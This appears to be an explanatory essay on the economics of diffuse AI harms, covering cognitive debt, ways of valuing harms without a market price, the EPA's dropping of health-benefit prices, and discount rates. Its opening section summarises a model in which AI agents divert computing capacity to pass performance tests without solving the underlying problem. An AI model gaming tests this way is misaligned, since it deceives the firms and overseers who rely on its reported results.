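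In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) finds one way that markets restrain harm. The model covers firms that use AI agents, not the labs that race to build them. An agent may divert computing capacity from useful work, for instance to pass a performance test without solving the underlying problem. When agents do less useful work, firms hire fewer people to work alongside them and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because its firm's profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent diverts less capacity.

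A shared danger weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion by all agents together raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. As an example, the paper cites a study that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after one faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike. Such a loss would reduce profits but not the agent's test score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agent. Each investor in AI capacity ignores its own small contribution to the risk. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers to estimate the size of these effects. Their central answers implied little diversion and little amplification by shared risk, but these answers are guesses.

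### Why slow harms drop out

None of these models measures whether competition has reduced any lab's safety spending. In each of them, the harm eventually costs the firm money, because a catastrophe wipes out its profits, a court orders damages or a shared loss cuts its income. Many diffuse harms would not give firms this reason for caution. Choi and colleagues also assume that an unsafe product does its damage in the period of its launch and that the firm can then withdraw it without further harm. If a chatbot took ten years to weaken its users' skills, the launch would look safe to both firms and neither would learn anything from it.

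In both models, firms would treat a harm that never affected their profits as no risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would race, and even a monopolist with no liability would launch at once in Choi and colleagues' model. So competition is not needed to explain why firms neglect such a harm, and it cannot reduce spending on preventing it, because a company that considers only its own costs would already spend nothing.

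Competition could still matter in two ways that these models leave out. Some labs pay for work on diffuse harms because their staff or founders care about it, and a lab that is barely ahead of its rivals has less time and money to spare for such work. Labs also compete for users, who tend to prefer flattering answers. A lab that made its chatbot less flattering might lose customers to one that did not, even if both would prefer the whole industry to change.

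### The ability to check what AI produces

*Cognitive Debt* does deal with a slow harm. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who decide how much of their thinking to hand over to AI. A person's unaided skill, *k*, changes from one period to the next according to

*k*′ = (1 − *δ*)*k* + *ℓ*(1 − *a*) + *νx*.

Skills fade at the rate *δ*. The person learns from the share of the work that AI does not do (1 − *a*) and from deliberate practice (*x*). Meng also tracks a "debt" of work that people produced with AI and could not have reproduced or checked without it. The debt does no visible damage until AI fails and someone has to find the mistakes.

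Society's capacity to find errors depends on everyone's combined skill. Meng models this capacity as *K* raised to a power between 0 and 1, where *K* is the total skill. With a power of ½, a 19% fall in total skill would reduce the capacity by 10%. One person's loss of skill has no noticeable effect on the capacity, so people deciding whether to rely on AI consider their own loss but ignore the loss to everyone who might have relied on them to catch an error. Loss of skill is therefore partly an externality, even though much of the loss falls on the company's own customers.

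Meng identifies two further harms that people ignore when they rely on AI. Their reliance makes a widespread failure more likely and more damaging, and it raises the output that employers expect, which pushes colleagues to rely on AI too. Meng concludes that people substitute AI for thinking more than is good for society, and proposes taxing this use. The conclusion applies only to use that replaces thought. An AI tutor that made students work through a problem could increase the shared capacity.

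In Meng's model, fragility grows during calm periods partly because of the model's assumptions. The debt compounds faster than skills fade, and people judge the danger only by how often AI has failed so far, so every quiet year makes them less careful. The model also assumes that society's capacity to check comes only from unaided human skill, so software that reliably checked other software's work would add nothing to it. Meng's main evidence is a field experiment in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse on a problem beyond its abilities. The experiment shows over-reliance on a particular task but doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, and Meng leaves open how large the effect is in practice.

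Being able to check AI's output is part of societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A well-trained profession or a trusted source of news protects people from falsehoods whichever company's model produced them, so the defence works without anyone tracing the harm. But because the benefit is shared, each organisation has reason to invest too little in resilience, as Bengio and colleagues argued.

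Low spending by labs doesn't prove that society as a whole spends too little on resilience. Governments already pay for schools, public health agencies and emergency services, which protect people. To show neglect, someone would have to compare the benefit of a little more spending on these defences with its cost, and the benefit is hard to value.

### What labs share anyway

Labs give away a good deal of safety work. Strauss and colleagues counted company papers on generative AI and found that about a sixth dealt with safety and reliability. Any competitor can read these papers. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and, with philanthropic donors, set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings.

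This is evidence that labs will pay for some public goods, which fits economists' prediction of too little such work rather than none. Olson would have expected a handful of large labs to organise more easily than their users. Publishing also costs a lab little once it has done the research for its own models, and it attracts researchers and improves the lab's reputation. Labs also benefit from safer rivals if one company's accident could bring strict rules for all of them. The joint fund's $10 million is small, about a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

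Published safety research may also reduce the danger by less than it seems to, because labs can respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Pinter finds a similar effect for firms that pay to check their AI agents. When all firms check more, AI does more useful work and wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and encourages some diversion again. Moving money from new AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off.

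In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if they published all their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Each lab would also bear the full danger added by its own research, because every advance would reach every lab. Labs instead publish safety findings and keep many capability advances secret. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could also use published capability findings.

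A stronger test of generosity is whether labs pay for research that mainly helps outsiders. OpenAI's study of emotional reliance and Anthropic's study of disempowerment come close to that kind of research, and both companies published their results, including some unflattering ones. Sharing the usage records that outside researchers lack would cost a lab more than publishing a paper, because the lab would also have to protect users' privacy.

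## How can harms without a market price be valued?

Anyone deciding what to spend on protecting people's skills or the information environment has no market price to use, and must instead rely on an estimate of what losing them would cost. Economists have developed methods for making such estimates, mainly to value clean air, unspoilt coastline and lower risks of death. Some would work for diffuse harms from AI, but they can only price an effect that has been measured, and researchers have barely begun to measure most of these harms.

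### Prices that people reveal

People often pay for small reductions in their risk of death, for example by buying a safer car or turning down a better-paid but more dangerous job. The value of a statistical life combines many such choices. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $1 million, which is not the amount any one person would accept in exchange for certain death.

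For 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors who have come to rely on AI miss enough tumours when working without it to cause one extra death per 100,000 examinations. At the department's value, the harm would be $132 per examination. The main weakness of this method is that it assumes people understand tiny risks and can afford to act on them. Poorer people pay less for the same safety, which is one reason agencies use a single figure for everyone. The method also covers only deaths, and most diffuse harms from AI don't kill anyone.

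Economists can use house prices to value things that have no market price, such as clean air. They compare similar homes in places with different air quality and treat the difference in price as what buyers pay for cleaner air. But places with clean air often have better schools or fewer jobs, which also affect prices. To isolate the effect of air quality, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone used a US law that forced counties above a pollution limit to clean up. In *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005), they estimated that the improvement raised the value of homes in those counties by about $45 billion during the 1970s.

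A similar study of AI might compare what parents pay for two tutoring services, one of which makes students attempt each problem before helping them. But the prices would leave out any loss of skill that parents hadn't noticed and any benefit to other people.

### Asking what people would pay

When there is no behaviour to observe, economists can use a survey method called contingent valuation. Interviewers describe a harm, a programme that would prevent it and a way of paying for the programme, usually a tax. They then ask whether the respondent would vote for it at a stated price. The price varies between respondents, and economists use the share who say yes at each price to estimate what the public would pay.

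The method became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Most Americans would never visit the coast, but the damage upset many of them, and the state of Alaska wanted to know what that loss was worth. Richard Carson and colleagues interviewed 1,043 people across the country about a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. The median household would make a one-time payment of $31, which came to $2.8 billion across about 91 million households. Exxon settled the civil claims of the state and federal governments for $900 million in 1991.

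Exxon funded research by critics of the method. In the best-known experiment, people said they would pay about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If the answers measured the value of birds, the last figure should have been much larger than the first. The critics thought people were expressing general support for a good cause.

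The US government needed rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could trust surveys that ask people what they would pay to prevent a harm. The panel concluded in 1993 that a well-designed survey could give a court a reasonable starting point, but it set demanding conditions. Interviewers should preferably meet people in person, ask them to vote on whether to prevent the harm at a stated price, and remind them of their limited budget and of other things they could buy. Researchers should also show that people would pay more to prevent a larger harm.

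The economist Jerry Hausman, who had edited a collection of the Exxon-funded research, was still unconvinced two decades later. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he argued that people overstate what they would pay because they never have to pay it, that their answers barely vary with the size of the harm, and that what they would pay differs too much from what they would accept as compensation. He preferred having no number to using one from such a survey, and would leave the decision to experts and legislators. Carson replied in the same journal that answers to good surveys do vary with the size of the harm, and that having no number often means counting the loss as zero.

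The largest later test concerned the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop and colleagues, including Carson, reported in *Science* in 2017 that the average household would pay at least $153 to prevent a similar spill, or $17.2 billion nationwide. A second group, who read a shorter list of injuries to wildlife and beaches, would pay $136. People were therefore willing to pay more to prevent the larger set of injuries, but whether a $17 difference is large enough depends on how much worse they should find the longer list.

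Researchers could run the same kind of survey for AI, asking households to vote on a tax to protect the information environment. But the oil surveys could show people maps of the affected shore and estimates of how many birds had died. Nobody can yet say how much less accurate AI will make the public's beliefs in ten years, or how much of the damage a given programme would prevent. Respondents would have to imagine the harm for themselves, so their answers would probably reflect how worried they were about AI in general.

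### Paying to avoid a loss or accepting it

The Arrow–Solow panel told researchers to ask what people would pay to prevent a harm, partly because asking what compensation they would accept for it gives much larger figures. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it. In a 2014 review of 76 studies, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found that the amount people would accept was on average about 3.3 times the amount they would pay, and that the gap was wider for environmental goods than for ordinary purchases.

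People tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it, partly because income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand, and partly because they dislike losing what they already have. The gap is larger for something hard to replace, such as the ability to write without help, than for something easy to replace, such as a mug.

Suppose 100 million people would each pay an illustrative $50 a year to keep a skill, but would each want $165 a year to lose it. The harm is $5 billion a year by the first measure and $16.5 billion by the second. Economists can't choose between them on statistical grounds alone, because the choice depends on what people are entitled to. If people have a right to products that don't quietly weaken their abilities, the developer should have to compensate them, so the second figure is relevant. If they have no such right, the first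 figure is relevant, because it measures what they would pay to persuade the developer to stop.

### Asking how satisfied people are

Another method uses surveys of life satisfaction, so people don't have to think about money or even know what is harming them. Researchers ask many people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then estimate how much a condition, such as living near an airport, lowers the score after allowing for age, health and income. They convert the difference into money, either by working out how much extra income would raise the score by the same amount or by using a standard value. The UK Treasury's guidance values one point for one person for one year at £13,000, in 2019 prices.

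In a hypothetical case where heavy chatbot use lowered a million people's satisfaction by 0.1 points for a year, the harm would be £1.3 billion. This method suits emotional dependence because a survey can detect the effect even on people who would never blame the chatbot. But researchers also need to know that the chatbot caused the fall. They can test this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of use, as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did in a 28-day trial, although a month is short for a harm that may take years to develop.

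The method's main weakness is that people adapt. Someone who has gradually stopped reading difficult books may be just as satisfied as before. The survey would then record no loss, even though many people would say that something valuable had gone.

### Leaving alone or leaving together

All these methods can mislead when one person's use of a product affects everyone else. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

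They first asked each student how much money it would take to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they set the payment by a procedure in which students could only lose by misstating their price. They then asked for the price if other participating students at the same university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, themselves included, to leave.

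| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount students would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users, but the average user would pay $24 for everyone, including themselves, to be without it. Both figures can be true if being left out is very unpleasant. If a student is $24 worse off using TikTok than in a world without it, and would lose another $55 by leaving alone, then being the only one without the app would leave them $79 worse off than if it didn't exist. Students use the app partly to avoid being left out, and when asked why they still used it, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

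To test whether the result reflected a general dislike of phones or technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep even when everyone else would lose them too. A more serious limitation is that only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass departure from Instagram would happen. Those who thought it more likely valued the app even less, so this doubt probably made the result look weaker than it was.

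Some AI harms spread in the same way. A student may prefer to write essays unaided but use a chatbot because classmates do and the teacher grades them against one another. An employee may rely on AI because colleagues have raised the output their manager expects, which is one of the effects in Meng's model of cognitive debt. If researchers asked such people how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI while others continued, the researchers would report a large benefit. To find out whether the group was in a trap, they would have to ask how people would value everyone stopping together.

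The best-known valuation of generative AI uses only the first question. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans got about $97 billion of value from it in 2024 beyond what they paid, based on how much people would need to be paid to give it up for a month. Much of this may be a real gain, since a chatbot that explains a medical letter is useful whether or not other people have one. But in settings where people compete, the figure also includes some of the disadvantage of being the only one without it.

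Even asking users how much they would value everyone leaving can't put a price on a harm they haven't noticed. The students knew that they were missing parties, or would miss them, but few people know whether their reasoning has got worse.

### The effect comes before the price

Valuing a harm means multiplying the number of people affected, the size of the effect on each and the price of one unit of that effect. Economists can disagree about the price, but even if they settled it, the total could be almost anything if nobody knew the size of the effect.

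Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 illustrate the problem. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June) found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August) found small gains from Khan Academy's exercises in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were about the same with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October) studied 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

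If an improvement of one standard deviation were worth $10,000 to a student over a lifetime, the tutor in Sierra Leone would be worth $2,600 per student, and the one at the American university would do $3,700 of harm. The $10,000 is invented, and a test score and a course grade are not really the same unit. A better estimate would change both figures without showing whether AI tutors are harmful. Averaging the trials would also be wrong, because they covered different students and different ways of using an AI tutor. In Sierra Leone a teacher ran the sessions, which may be why students used the tutor for learning.

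The evidence on loss of skill more consistently suggests harm, but it is limited. The evidence that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours comes from a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. The study compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

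Experiments give firmer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but 17% worse than the control group in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study supported by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, and those without averaged 67%.

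These experiments show that AI can stop people learning something new over a few hours or lessons. The Polish study is closer to the harm that worries people most, the decline of skills they already have, but it covered only a few months. None of the three studies shows whether the loss lasts or how quickly people recover with practice. The price also depends on how often AI fails, because, as in Meng's model, the missing skill does most damage when AI fails.

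### When the evidence is weak

A developer could use this uncertainty to defend its budget, arguing that it would be wasteful to spend heavily on preventing a harm that may be small or may turn out to be a benefit. This argument is partly right. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm and a 90% chance of doing none. The expected harm is $10 million, and under the earlier safeguards formula, the best spending for society is √10 − 1, or about $2.2 million. If the $100 million harm were certain, the best spending would be $9 million.

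Society can also pay for research into the question. If a study could settle it before anyone had to choose safeguards, there would be a 90% chance of spending nothing on them and a 10% chance of spending the full $9 million and still suffering $10 million of harm. The expected cost would fall from $5.3 million to $1.9 million, so the study is worth up to $3.4 million to society, more than it should spend on safeguards while the question is open.

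Without the study, a company that expects to pay 4% of the harm spends nothing and expects to pay $0.4 million. With the study, it expects to pay $0.3 million, so it would pay at most $0.1 million for research worth $3.4 million to everyone. It might even pay to avoid the research, since a finding of harm could help people sue. The same incentives that keep spending on safeguards low can therefore also keep the evidence weak.

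Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found signs of such neglect. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers published at leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only 10 on risks to thinking and mental health. From 2022 to 2025, they found two papers on addiction and none on loss of skill. Seven American and Chinese developers also said little about these risks in their model documentation. The conference search would have missed research in education and medicine, where the Turkish and Polish studies appeared, so it shows only what AI specialists work on.

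Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons besides money. Academics, like labs, may prefer harms that are easy to test for, because they need publishable results, and many follow the industry's choice of subjects. These explanations are the pair's own untested judgement.

Air pollution shows how much the evidence of a harm can improve when someone pays for research. No single company had a reason to fund studies of fine particles. The US government has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research into their effects since it first set a limit for them in 1997, according to Resources for the Future. Expert panels now agree that breathing these particles causes early deaths, and life expectancy has risen where the air has become cleaner.

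The argument that a harm lacks evidence because research on it lacks funding has limits too, since anyone could say the same of an invented harm. It is more convincing when small, cheap studies have already found an effect, as they have for learning, than when researchers have looked and found little. It supports paying for research first, and for expensive safeguards only if that research finds evidence of harm.

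### Should some harms have no price?

Some people object to pricing these harms at all. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), the political scientist Steven Kelman argued that some acts are wrong even when their benefits exceed their costs, and that putting a price on something can make people value it less. On this view, a company should not manipulate voters even if they would pay very little to prevent it. Methods based on payment also give more weight to people with more money, so a billionaire's wish for honest news would count for more than a cleaner's.

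Defenders of pricing reply that budgets force a choice. A government that spends $5 million on preventing manipulation but refuses to spend $6 million has implicitly limited what it will pay for prevention, and publishing an estimate at least lets people debate that limit. Both sides may be right about different decisions. A legislature can forbid manipulation, as it forbids fraud, without estimating the harm from each case, but it still has to decide how many investigators to hire.

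The objection does not justify leaving a harm out of a calculation that includes everything else, as happened with air pollution in the United States in 2026.

### When an agency stops pricing deaths

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how much a rule would reduce pollution, how many early deaths that would prevent and, using the value of a statistical life, what preventing them was worth. The harm is diffuse, because doctors can't trace a particular heart attack to a particular chimney and the deaths appear only in statistics on large populations.

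In January 2026 the agency stopped assigning money values to the health effects of fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) argued in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines that earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air was cleaner and the remaining effects were harder to estimate. It promised to keep counting emissions in tons and to restore the money values once it was confident in the modelling. A spokesperson quoted by The Republic said the agency still considered and valued health effects.

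The weak-evidence defence appears here in an official document, and it has some basis. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) had priced an earlier, stricter version of the turbine rule. It gave two estimates of the health benefits, $195 million and $674 million, based on different studies of how pollution affects health. Subtracting the harm from extra ammonia and carbon dioxide, and $166 million in costs to industry, left a net loss of $59 million by the first estimate and a net gain of $340 million by the second. Pricing showed what the rule's net value depended on and roughly how much was at stake either way, but not whether the rule was worthwhile.

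The 2026 analysis values the final rule's savings in dollars but reports its effect on emissions only in tons. It estimates that the rule will save operators between $34 million and $87 million, mostly because it allows some large, efficient turbines to emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. EPA's figures for these emissions, added up over the years to 2032, range from a cut of about 765 tons to an increase of about 220 tons, so the effect on health could be good or bad. The savings include fuel over each turbine's 30-year life, whereas the emissions estimates stop at 2032.

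Resources for the Future points out that costs are uncertain too, since nobody can predict how cheaply engineers will learn to meet a new limit, yet the EPA still puts them in dollars. It also notes that studies have found no level below which fine particles stop causing deaths, and so rejects the suggestion that air within the legal limit may be harmless. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, noted in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that some earlier rules on toxic pollutants had described health benefits without pricing them, but added that a sophisticated comparison needs an attempt to price both costs and benefits.

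The EPA soon did the same with a larger decision, repealing amendments that had tightened limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). The official assessment listed heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the effects of breathing particles but did not count or price any of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*.

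Outsiders can still value the harm from air pollution now that the government has stopped doing so. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing greenhouse-gas standards for cars and power plants, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle limits, would cause 95,000 early deaths from dirtier air between 2032 and 2050. For the power plants alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the agency's claimed savings. The institute has openly criticised the agency, and its projections depend on assumptions about electricity demand decades ahead. But outsiders could make these estimates because air pollution already had a large body of research and a standard method. No outside institute could yet do the same for loss of skill or damage to the information environment.

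Dropping the prices did not remove every protection. In 2024 the agency lowered the national limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. The Trump administration later asked a federal appeals court to throw out the limit, but the court refused in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency must set such national limits to protect health, without considering cost. Limits for new turbines are not protected in this way, because the law requires the agency to consider cost when it sets them.

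## How much should harms that arrive later count?

Economists who agree on what a harm would cost may still disagree about how much it should count today if it is decades away. They usually reduce its weight by a fixed percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a harm worth $1 million counts for about $744,000 if it is ten years away and $228,000 if it is fifty years away. These amounts are all in today's prices, so the reduction is not an adjustment for inflation.

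The discount rate makes little difference to a copyright claim that a court will settle within three years, but it could determine whether anyone acts on a loss of skill that takes a generation to appear.

### The Ramsey rule

The standard way to choose a discount rate for society goes back to a theory of saving that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Suppose the average person consumes *c* dollars' worth of goods and services a year, and an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−*η*) to them. A dollar is then worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2. Suppose also that the weight society gives to future wellbeing itself falls at a rate of *δ* a year.

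A dollar that arrives in *t* years then adds e^(−*δt*) × *c*ₜ^(−*η*) to welfare, while a dollar today adds *c*₀^(−*η*). If consumption grows at a yearly rate *g*, then *c*ₜ = *c*₀ × e^(*gt*). Dividing the later dollar's value by today's gives

e^(−*δt*) × e^(−*ηgt*) = e^(−(*δ* + *ηg*)*t*).

The value of a dollar therefore falls each year at the rate

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Economists call *δ* the rate of pure time preference. A positive *δ* means an injury in 2076 matters less than an identical injury in 2026, only because it happens later. Ramsey thought this "ethically indefensible". The usual defence of a small positive *δ* is that some disaster might wipe people out before the harm reaches them.

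The other term, *ηg*, reflects changes in wealth over time rather than impatience. If people in 2076 are much richer, losing a dollar will hurt them less. *η* also measures how much someone objects to inequality among people alive today. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a value of 1.25 in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury. At that value, an extra dollar for one person counts 2.4 times as much as an extra dollar for someone with twice the income. If future people were poorer, *g* would be negative, and harm to them could count for more than harm today.

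### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers was about climate change. *The Economics of Climate Change*, a 2006 review led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *A Review of the Stern Review* (2007) that the review's urgency came mainly from its choice of discount rate.

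| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (*δ*) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Fall in a dollar's value with wealth (*η*) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (*g*) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight of a $1 million harm in 10 years | $870,000 | $585,000 |
| Weight of a $1 million harm in 50 years | $499,000 | $68,800 |

Stern chose *δ* on ethical grounds. He argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them, and set *δ* at 0.1% rather than zero only to allow for the chance of human extinction. That figure implies about a 10% chance that humanity will not survive the next hundred years.

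Nordhaus chose *δ* and *η* together to make his model match the returns people earn on investments. If capital earns 5.5% a year, $68,800 invested today grows to $1 million in 50 years. A society that spent more than $68,800 today to prevent a $1 million harm in 50 years would leave its descendants worse off than if it had invested the money for them. Nordhaus also thought that a government should not impose a philosopher's view of time preference on citizens whose saving shows a different one.

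*δ* accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates, so the dispute is not only about whether future people matter. With Stern's *δ* and Nordhaus's other numbers, the rate would still be 4.1%. Nordhaus showed something similar by rerunning his climate model. With Stern's values, the best tax on carbon was roughly ten times higher. When he kept the near-zero *δ* but raised *η* until the model again matched market returns, the tax fell almost to its original level. Stern and Nordhaus therefore also disagreed about whether market returns should determine the discount rate.

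Someone can reject Stern's ethics and still doubt that market returns should set the discount rate. Investment markets show how living people trade their own present against their own future, but people not yet born don't take part. Nordhaus's argument also works best if someone actually invests the $68,800 and pays the victims. Nobody sets up such a fund for people who might lose skills to AI, and money might not replace what they lost.

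Economists who want to use market returns still have to decide which ones. Shares have earned much more than government bonds over the long run, largely because they are riskier. Freeman and Groom put the extra return on British shares at about 5% a year, while inflation-protected British government bonds currently yield about 2%. The higher return is the right comparison only for public projects whose benefits are as sensitive to the economy as share prices are, and they estimate that the average project is less than half as sensitive. They conclude that economists often overstate the gap between market rates and rates based on welfare, especially under current conditions. For safe investments, both methods now give about 2% in Britain, so this part of the dispute matters less there, though the ethical part remains.

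### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next century. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% permanently. A future harm's weight should be the average of its weights under those two rates, which is higher than its weight at the average rate of 4%.

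| Years until a $1 million harm | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $608,000 | $34,000 | $321,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $1,200 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $137,000 | $1 | $68,000 | 1.3% |

After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so nearly all of it comes from the 1% case. At a 4% rate, the harm would have counted as only $20,000.

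This result depends on the uncertainty lasting. If good and bad decades alternated around a known average, they would largely cancel out. Freeman and Groom tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that the possibility of a long period of slower growth justified a decline in the rate, but that ordinary ups and downs were too small and too brief to justify a steep one. Their estimate of the risk-free rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years and very little after that.

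The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the discount rate rises with time if the same averaging is applied to the future value of an investment instead of the present value of a harm. He and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by accounting for how much people would value money in each case, and again found a declining rate.

### What experts and governments choose

Economists who study discounting now disagree less than Stern and Nordhaus did. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended discount rate for long-term public projects was 2%. More than three-quarters found that rate acceptable, and over 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. They agreed much less on the reasons. The most common answer for *δ* was zero, in line with Stern's view, but the average was 1.1%. Most respondents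 did not derive their rate from the simple Ramsey rule.

Britain has recently moved towards this consensus. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending and regulation, used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, according to HM Treasury. The 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for *δ*, 2% for growth (an *η* of 1 multiplied by 2% expected growth) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom, who co-wrote the expert survey, reviewed these numbers in 2026. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised *η* to 1.25, and subtracted half a point because the possibility of economic disaster gives people a reason to save. They rounded the resulting 1.875% to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and foreign practice, then added 1% for the risk of a typical project. The government adopted 3% as its headline rate in the autumn of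 2026, and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

In the review, Freeman and Groom proposed a discount rate of only 1.5% for projects that pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic, because a dollar of benefit is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. Under their full schedule, preventing a $1 million harm in 50 years is worth $251,000 today for an ordinary project and $524,000 for this kind of insurance. There is a good case for applying the lower rate to protection against an AI catastrophe. There may also be a case for applying it to keeping people able to work without AI, if those skills would be most valuable during a widespread AI failure.

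The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Circular A-4, guidance from 2003, directed agencies to calculate the effects of regulations at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, the higher being an estimate of what private capital earns. In November 2023 the Biden administration made 2% the central rate, with lower rates for the distant future. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article on the revision, explains that the revision also replaced the 7% rate with a separate adjustment for private investment that a policy displaces.

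Agencies began applying the revision to proposed rules in March 2024, and the White House withdrew it in February 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts. The Trump administration brought back the 2003 version, and two months later Vought (2025) reinstated a 1992 circular on federal spending in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. A harm of $1 million in 50 years counted for $372,000 at the 2023 rate. It now counts for $228,000 or $34,000, depending on which of the two older rates an official emphasises.

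### What a company counts

Companies usually discount the future much more steeply than either government. A company's hurdle rate is the yearly return it demands before investing. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the heads of large American firms for a 1995 paper and found an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation. Ravi Jagannathan and colleagues, in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (2016), reported an average of about 15% before inflation, roughly twice what it cost the firms to raise money. One reason was that firms were short of managers and staff, so taking on a profitable project could keep them from a better one.

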